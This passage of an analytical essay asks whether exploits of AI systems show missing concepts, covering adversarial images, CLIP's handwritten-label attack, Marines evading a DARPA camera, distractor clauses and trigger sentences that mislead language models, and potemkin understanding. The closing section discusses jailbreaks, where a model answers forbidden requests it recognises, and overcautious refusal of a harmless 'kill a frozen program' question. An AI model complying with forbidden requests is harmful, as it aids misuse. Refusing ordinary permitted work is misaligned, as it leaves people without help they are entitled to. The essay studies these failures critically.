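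This criticism weakens Zhou and Firestone's figures more than their explanation of the errors. People distinguish between looking like a dog, as a cloud might, and appearing to actually be a dog. A classifier can't express that difference because it must choose one of its labels for every picture. "Bagel" may be a reasonable choice of the label that best fits a golden blob, even if it is a bad description of what the blob is.

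Zhou and Firestone also conjecture that if an attack is visible and fools many systems, people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. People did well at picking the networks' label when the alternatives were random, but slightly worse than chance when the alternatives were tempting, so the conjecture holds only if a very loose resemblance is enough.

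### Pictures built to change what people see

Later researchers got much larger effects by computing the changes on adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed online participants altered pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. With the largest changes, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the researchers designed the changes to make people see a particular animal, participants reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same overall size computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect.

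These were not tiny changes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers that make up a picture, the largest would shift each one by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077$$

on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 of 255 brightness steps. It is also unclear whether people were making a mistake. If the altered picture now contains a recognisable frog, someone who reports a frog has read it correctly. Elsayed and colleagues could speak of errors because people with more time generally gave the original answer. Gaziv and colleagues found much the same effect at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, which suggests that their pictures really did look like something else. What they measured is how well a network can steer human perception, and that requires the two to share many features.

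*L-WISE* (2024) used the same technique to make photographs of moths and close-up images of skin look more typical of their true class, which helped people identify them correctly. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) instead used pictures on the border between two classes to bring out differences in what individual people see.

However, adversarial training does not make a network classify as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four of the most robust classifiers and generated 1,008 pictures that each made two of them disagree. One network might call a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people chose between the two networks' labels, with ten people judging each picture. The networks matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of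 the other nine people matched it 85% to 87% of the time.

The figures near 50% look worse than they are, because the design forced the average across all four networks to be about 50%. The two networks being compared always gave opposite answers, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. One network could still have done much better than the rest. In simulations, a network that shared people's judgement scored about 86% to 88%, but none of the real networks stood out.

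Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to generate the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Two networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so the networks were no closer to one another than to people. This is roughly what we would expect if each network had its own substitute rules, which overlapped with human categories but departed from them in different ways.

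### Performance and competence

An error can reflect missing knowledge or something that stops a system from using its knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates these cases with a distinction from linguistics between **competence**, which is what a system knows, and **performance**, which is what it does when asked to show it. For example, babies probably drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. They stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a support.

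The distinction can also provide evidence that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the physical obstacle, missing competence became the more likely explanation.

Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. It is unfair to show a person and a network a picture whose changes are too small for a screen to display, and then credit the person with a better concept of a panda, because the person sees only the original picture. It is fairer to have both judge whether two simple shapes are the same or different, because the shapes are easy to see and both have the same two answers to choose from. In a study that Firestone cites,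 people needed six examples to learn one such task, while the best of several convolutional networks was no better than chance after a million. That is good evidence that those networks lacked something people have.

Firestone and Dujmović's team disagree about how much of the difference between people and networks would remain in a fair test. Zhou and Firestone attribute people's failure to decipher the faintest attacks to the limits of human eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also misclassify objects in unusual poses or colours, which people see perfectly well.

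A Go program that lets its opponent capture a ring is in much the same situation as Nim. KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, and the move that would save the ring is among its options. It wasn't short of time either, since Wang and colleagues gave it a billion visits on some of these positions. By contrast, the pass attack exposes a failure of performance if Cohen's diagnosis is right, because KataGo recognises the dead stones and only passes at the wrong time.

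It would be unfair to compare KataGo without search to a player who has a minute to count liberties. A fair test would let KataGo search and give the player time to think, then have both identify which of the same rings need defending, with no hint that any ring is in danger.

If Wu's explanation is right, the network miscounts on a large ring because the count keeps travelling round it. More layers would make the total worse by letting the count complete more laps. The failure would then be one of competence, because the rule itself is at fault, and not a result of the network's fixed number of layers. It would differ from a listener losing track of a long sentence through lack of working memory, since more memory would help the listener.

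This distinction is harder to draw for systems whose knowledge and processing are so closely linked, but researchers find it useful well beyond vision. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies it to comparisons between language models and people.

### Real patterns that people do not notice

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner questions whether all these misclassifications are mistakes. Classifiers trained only on perturbed, mislabelled pictures can learn to recognise normal ones, so at least some of the patterns in the perturbations carry real information. Evolution shaped our sense of which patterns are natural by favouring those that helped our ancestors survive, so we may not notice every pattern worth knowing about. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor and see real contrasts in each other's plumage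 that most people cannot. A network's strange answer might likewise follow a real pattern that is unfamiliar to us.

Buckner says that some patterns may instead be artefacts, which arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. Someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed, but anyone else will draw the wrong conclusion. To tell artefacts from other patterns, Buckner suggests looking for the same pattern with very different methods. If it keeps turning up, it is less likely to be an artefact.

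The problem with this defence is that a classifier can rely on a real pattern and still give the wrong answer. A classifier that relies on a faint texture common in photographs of cats has learned something true about photographs. But if an attacker adds that texture to a picture of a dog, the classifier is wrong to call it a cat, because the picture still shows a dog. To have the concept of a cat, the classifier would need to recognise that the texture, which usually indicates a cat, doesn't indicate one here.

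Some errors also do badly on Buckner's own test. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, each of the four networks agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures aimed at other networks, but only about half the time on pictures aimed at itself. Many of the errors were therefore specific to one network. The researchers had deliberately sought disagreements, though, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that fool many networks at once. A more general difficulty is that the classifiers Salvatore and colleagues studied confidently accept a vast range of static as cats, and it is hard to believe that a real pattern lies behind all of it.

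In Go, the rules determine whether a program's strange judgement is sound. A move that looks absurd to every professional may rest on a pattern that no person has noticed, and if it does, the program should tend to win with it. Game results don't support KataGo's judgement of rings in this way, because the stones it considers safe are captured.

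## Exploits by hand outside games

Go is an unusually good place to learn from an exploit, for four reasons:

- The rules fix the right answer.
- The program plainly aims to win, so it can't have let a ring die for some other purpose.
- The fault repeats across many different positions.
- Changing a single stone can show what causes it.

Exploits of cameras, image classifiers and chatbots rarely meet all four conditions, and each unmet condition allows another explanation. If the right answer is debatable, the system may have given a sensible answer to a different question. If its aim is unclear, it may have understood the situation and done something else. A failure that nobody has repeated could be due to chance, and many causes remain possible until someone varies the circumstances.

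### A word stuck to an apple

CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. It can classify a picture by picking the best match from a list of labels. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that sticking a handwritten label on an object, such as the word "iPod" on an apple, could often change CLIP's answer. The attack needs only pen and paper, and they remark that six-year-olds could carry it out.

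The likely cause is that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron that responds to a photograph of a spider, to the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs across a picture of a dog can therefore make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

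Goh and colleagues treat the handwritten labels as a proof of concept and give no success rate for them. Their figures come from 1,000 photographs on which a computer printed the same text in eight places. Their classifier, a simple one fitted to CLIP's activations, named 74.2% of the photographs correctly before they added any text.

| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
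|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The researchers chose text they expected to work, either by looking for neurons that responded to it or by trying class names, so a word picked at random would probably do worse. Still, the fault repeats across varied pictures, and anyone can isolate its cause by removing the label.

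It is less clear what the right answer is, or what task CLIP is performing. CLIP learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them, and the words in a picture are usually a good guide to that text. A person can describe the picture as an apple with a misleading label, but a classifier has to choose between "apple" and "iPod". When people offered CLIP fuller descriptions, such as an apple with a piece of paper that says "iPod", the attack worked much less often. CLIP evidently had information about both the fruit and the label, but the short list of answers had no option that included both.

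The attack therefore suggests that CLIP uses a substitute rule, which treats the name of a thing as a sign that the thing is there. This rule gives the right answer for most shop fronts and book covers, but the wrong one when someone sticks the name on something else. The attack is poor evidence that CLIP lacks the concept of an apple.

People have a milder form of the same problem. In the Stroop effect, they are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour a word is printed in if the word spells a different colour. When Goh and colleagues gave CLIP this task, it made a great many errors. They point out that people can slow down when a task is hard, but CLIP can't. Some of the difference may therefore reflect performance rather than competence.

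### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes the best-known human exploit of a camera, which Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the sensor without being detected.

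All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Scharre got the story from Phil Root, a DARPA official.

This is an anecdote, and retellings differ slightly. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards and the training time as a week. The only measurement is the count of eight out of eight. Eight successes in eight attempts would put the chance of getting through between 63% and 100%, by the method that gave 78% to 100% for Pelrine's captured rings. That range is too narrow, because at least four of the Marines went in pairs, and a pair under one box is a single attempt.

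The story meets two of the conditions. The contest had a clear rule for who won, and the system had the single task of detecting people. The tricks also varied, which makes luck less likely. But nobody reports changing one thing at a time. If the same Marine had first walked and then somersaulted along the same route, and the system had caught only the walk, the cause would be much clearer. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the system was simply working badly that day.

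The somersaults are better evidence than the box that the system lacked a concept of a person. A human guard would recognize a man rolling across a field, but might not know that someone was inside a box until it moved. The system had most plausibly learned to detect people walking, since this is mostly what it had seen, rather than people in general. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023.

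### Five small kiwis

Anyone who can type can try to exploit a language model, and one popular way is to add an irrelevant detail to a school arithmetic problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a further test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer.

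In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Correct with new names and numbers | Correct with a useless clause as well |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
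| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

These results are for models from 2024, which newer ones have long since replaced. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that, instead of reasoning formally, such models imitate the steps they saw in training, where nearly every number in a problem was meant to be used. Several of the models barely improved when they were shown eight worked solutions to the same problem, without the useless clause, just before they answered. Some weaker models improved a lot, which is hard to explain if none of them could tell which details mattered.

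Critics first attacked a different part of the paper, its claim that new names and numbers alone make models worse. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, found no significant change for 21 of the 25 models. Three did worse and one did better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also been struck by how much the scores varied from one set of 100 problems to the next, but some variation is bound to occur. If a model has a 94.9% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems will typically vary by

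$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.949 \times 0.051} \approx 2.2$$

percentage points. GPT-4o's scores varied by 1.9.

The new problems were also slightly harder. In one template, a total that was originally 62 toys could be anywhere from 100 to 500. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers. They re-tested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight, and the larger numbers could explain the change in four of those. They also tried four other formats for the worked examples, two of which had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant with any of these formats.

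In reply to the statistical criticism, Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, so a model that succeeds with one set of names and fails with another has already shown a weakness. This argument is fair for changes of name but less convincing for changes of number, because a person can understand a problem and still make a mistake adding 347 and 285.

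None of this explains the kiwis. When Ivanova and colleagues applied the same statistical tests to the useless clauses, every model did significantly worse.

### The same model with clearer questions

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes repeating the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with useless clauses, so the experimenters had Opus write new ones in the same style. Accuracy on the 945 usable problems fell by almost the same amount as in 2024.

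They then asked another model, GPT-5.5, which of the added clauses were truly irrelevant, and it approved only 117. One approved clause was that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. A typical rejected clause added a second price for an item, from the month before, so a reader might reasonably wonder which price to use. On the 117 approved problems, no model's accuracy fell by more than two points, which could easily be chance.

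When a new model passes a test that an old one failed, the diagnosis of the old model may still have been right. The new model may have learned the missing concept, or its developers may have trained it on similar questions, as Wu trained KataGo on rings. This experiment is more informative because it included the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper appeared. That version's large drop also disappeared on the filtered problems, so the difference must come from the problems and not from progress in AI.

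The experimenters present their result partly as a sign that the findings of 2024 no longer describe the best models. Their data suggest the stronger conclusion that those findings partly reflected unclear questions from the start. For example, one of the original questions was how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donations, but a reader could easily think the question was about the food that was left, and the wording, unlike the rules of Go, does not settle which answer is right.

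The model's aim is uncertain for a similar reason. People usually mention a detail for a purpose, so a model that tries to work out what the questioner wants may use the detail. The experimenters argue that the models were doing this.

That defence works for the loaves but not for the kiwis, since small kiwis still count towards the total. It also fails for another original problem, in which Liam buys school supplies at today's prices and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The problem asks what Liam should pay now, which is 291 dollars, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered 261.90.

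The filtering may also have removed the problems that mislead models, because the language model doing the filtering may classify a clause that misleads language models in general as relevant. When Opus filtered the same problems, it kept 36% instead of 12%, and accuracy again barely fell. But Opus is also a language model, and it had written the clauses. It would have been better to give the problems to people and keep those on which nearly everyone ignored the clause. With only 117 problems and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly four points, so the experiment can rule out a drop of 30 points but not one of three.

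Two edited problems could distinguish a misunderstanding from a reasonable guess. In one, five of Oliver's kiwis are smaller than average, and in the other he gives five away. A model that subtracts five both times is turning numbers into operations regardless of what the words mean, while one that subtracts only when he gives the kiwis away has told the cases apart correctly.

### Sentences that a computer found and anyone can type

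Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched by computer for a mathematical counterpart to the cyclic attack, a sentence that would lead a model to the wrong answer when added to any problem. They had one language model rewrite problems while another, DeepSeek V3, tried to solve them. Of 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had originally got right, it got 574 wrong in some rewritten form. DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers, also got the rewritten versions of 114 of these wrong.

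When the researchers checked R1's failures by hand, only 60% of the rewritten problems had kept their original meaning. R1 was wrong on about 80% of those, so about 55 of the 114 failures were genuine.

Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences from these that did not depend on the problem. They were advice to save at least 20% of earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They added the sentences to 225 new problems. With all three taken together, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. They describe this as an increase of more than 300%, but tripling is an increase of 200%.

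Even the tripling may be mostly an effect of how they counted. A problem counted as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to go wrong on each one. If it makes a mistake in 1.5% of single attempts, then three independent attempts with no added sentence would produce at least one mistake in

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of problems. For a smaller model trained on R1's output, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Mistakes tend to cluster on the hardest problems, which would lower both estimates, so the sentences may still have had some effect. But it was probably much smaller than the headline suggests.

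The results for single sentences avoid this difficulty. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the advice about saving multiplied it by 1.7. The sentence about cats left R1's error rate unchanged in Rajeev and colleagues' table, although they write that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. All these figures are based on very few mistakes, since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four.

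The question about 175 is also relevant, because it suggests an answer. The researchers' example is a problem about the weights of two men, Jim and Bob, and they list the model's answer as changing from 171.43 to 160. The correct answer is 160, so either they printed the numbers in the wrong order or the question helped the model.

Mathematics problems usually have one right answer, and adding a sentence is as clean an edit as adding a stone in Go, but the sentences don't produce a repeatable fault. With the best of the three, R1's error rate was 3%, so a person would have to try about 33 problems, on average, to see one wrong answer, and R1 would have got some of those wrong without the added sentence. By contrast, Pelrine captured the ring in 15 games out of 15. The sentences are extremely easy to use, but they barely amount to an exploit and are very little evidence of what R1 understood.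 R1 dates from early 2025, so its error rates are no guide to the models of late 2026.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Researchers can also ask a language model what a concept means, which they cannot do with KataGo. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When it then had to complete a poem in that scheme, it wrote a line that did not fit, and when asked, it correctly said that the line did not rhyme.

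Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after the same fake villages to which Goodfellow and colleagues compared image classifiers. Their argument starts from why exams work for people. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Let *f* be someone's way of sorting examples, *f\** the correct way, and *F<sub>h</sub>* all the ways that people actually use. A set of questions *S* is a good exam, which they call a keystone, if

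$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

Passing an exam shows that a learner has the concept only if the learner makes the kinds of mistakes people make. An ordinary arithmetic exam would not expose someone who meant "quus" by "plus", where quus matches addition except on numbers larger than any in the exam. Examiners needn't worry about this because nobody makes that mistake. If language models have stranger misconceptions than people, they can pass human exams without having the concepts.

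The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They judged about 27% of the examples incorrectly, which is published as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

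Defining a concept is a different task from sorting cases or using the concept. By the standard applied to KataGo, then, the models had a partial grasp of the concepts and, like many students, were better at describing them than at using them. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They offer examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison with people.

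They answer part of this objection. They accept that a student who can recite the quadratic formula may not understand it before using it a few times. So they also considered just the cases in which a model had defined a concept and judged several examples correctly. Its performance on further examples was only modestly better.

The right answer is clearer for some of the concepts than for others. A computer can check whether a strategy in a game is dominant, meaning it does better than the alternatives whatever the other players do. But to test the models on psychological biases, the researchers used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists judged which biases the posts showed, and experts can disagree about that. Writing a sonnet takes skill as well as knowledge. Models process text in chunks that do not directly show how a word sounds,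 so a model may know what a rhyme is and still be bad at producing one.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence on whether a model lacks a concept or has a slightly wrong one. The researchers asked each model to write either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then showed it the text in a separate conversation and asked which it was. The model's answer should match what it was asked to write if it has a stable rule, even a wrong one, and should often differ if it has none. The two differed in about 32% of cases for GPT-4o and about 2% for DeepSeek R1.

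The difference between the models is at least as interesting as the contradictions that Mancoridis and colleagues stress. When R1 had to produce examples, it was wrong about 39% of the time, yet it hardly ever disagreed with itself. That pattern fits a model that consistently applies a different rule or consistently disagrees with the graders. GPT-4o's errors look more like those of a model with no single rule. These models are all out of date, so the percentages matter less than the method, which can distinguish these two explanations when a failure rate alone cannot.

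### Breaking a rule without misunderstanding it

Rajeev and colleagues call a wrong answer to a mathematics problem a "jailbreak", but the word normally means getting a model to break a rule about its behaviour, such as a rule against helping people build weapons. A wrong answer is usually better evidence about the model's concepts than a broken rule.

To refuse a forbidden request, a model has to recognise that the rule applies, give the rule priority over its training to be helpful, and then refuse. If it answers instead, the answer doesn't show which step failed. Similarly, a shop assistant who sells cigarettes to a fifteen-year-old may have misjudged the customer's age, or may have known the age and the law but wanted to avoid an argument.

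Some made-up numbers show how misleading the failures can be. Suppose that a model recognises 99% of forbidden requests and refuses 90% of those it recognises, and that it answers all the others. The share it answers is

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.90 = 10.9\%$$

but only one percentage point of this comes from requests it failed to recognise. More than nine times out of ten, the model had sorted the request correctly and answered anyway. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that it had no idea what the rule meant.

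Accurate, relevant help with a forbidden task is evidence that the model understood what the person wanted, since it could hardly have given such help otherwise. The model might still lack a concept of what makes the task harmful, but the help alone doesn't show that the concept is missing.

KataGo's case is simpler than a language model's because KataGo has no goal that conflicts with winning, so conflicting goals can't explain why it ignores a doomed ring of stones. Developers train a language model both to help and to follow rules, and these aims conflict when a user makes a forbidden request. The right answer may also be less certain than in Go, because companies forbid different things and their rules leave room for judgement.

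Researchers can test a model's judgement separately from its actions by showing it varied requests and asking only which ones the rule forbids. If it sorts them well but still answers the forbidden ones, it has the concept but does not apply it. If it sorts them badly, there is a better case that it lacks the concept.

Refusals of harmless requests can also reveal more than failures to refuse harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen program but helps when the question says "close". Answering is both helpful and harmless, so a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its rule against causing harm can't explain the refusal. Because only one word changed, the different response can be traced to that word. If the same thing happened with many other harmless questions, it would be good evidence that the model was reacting to violent words and not to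 any danger.
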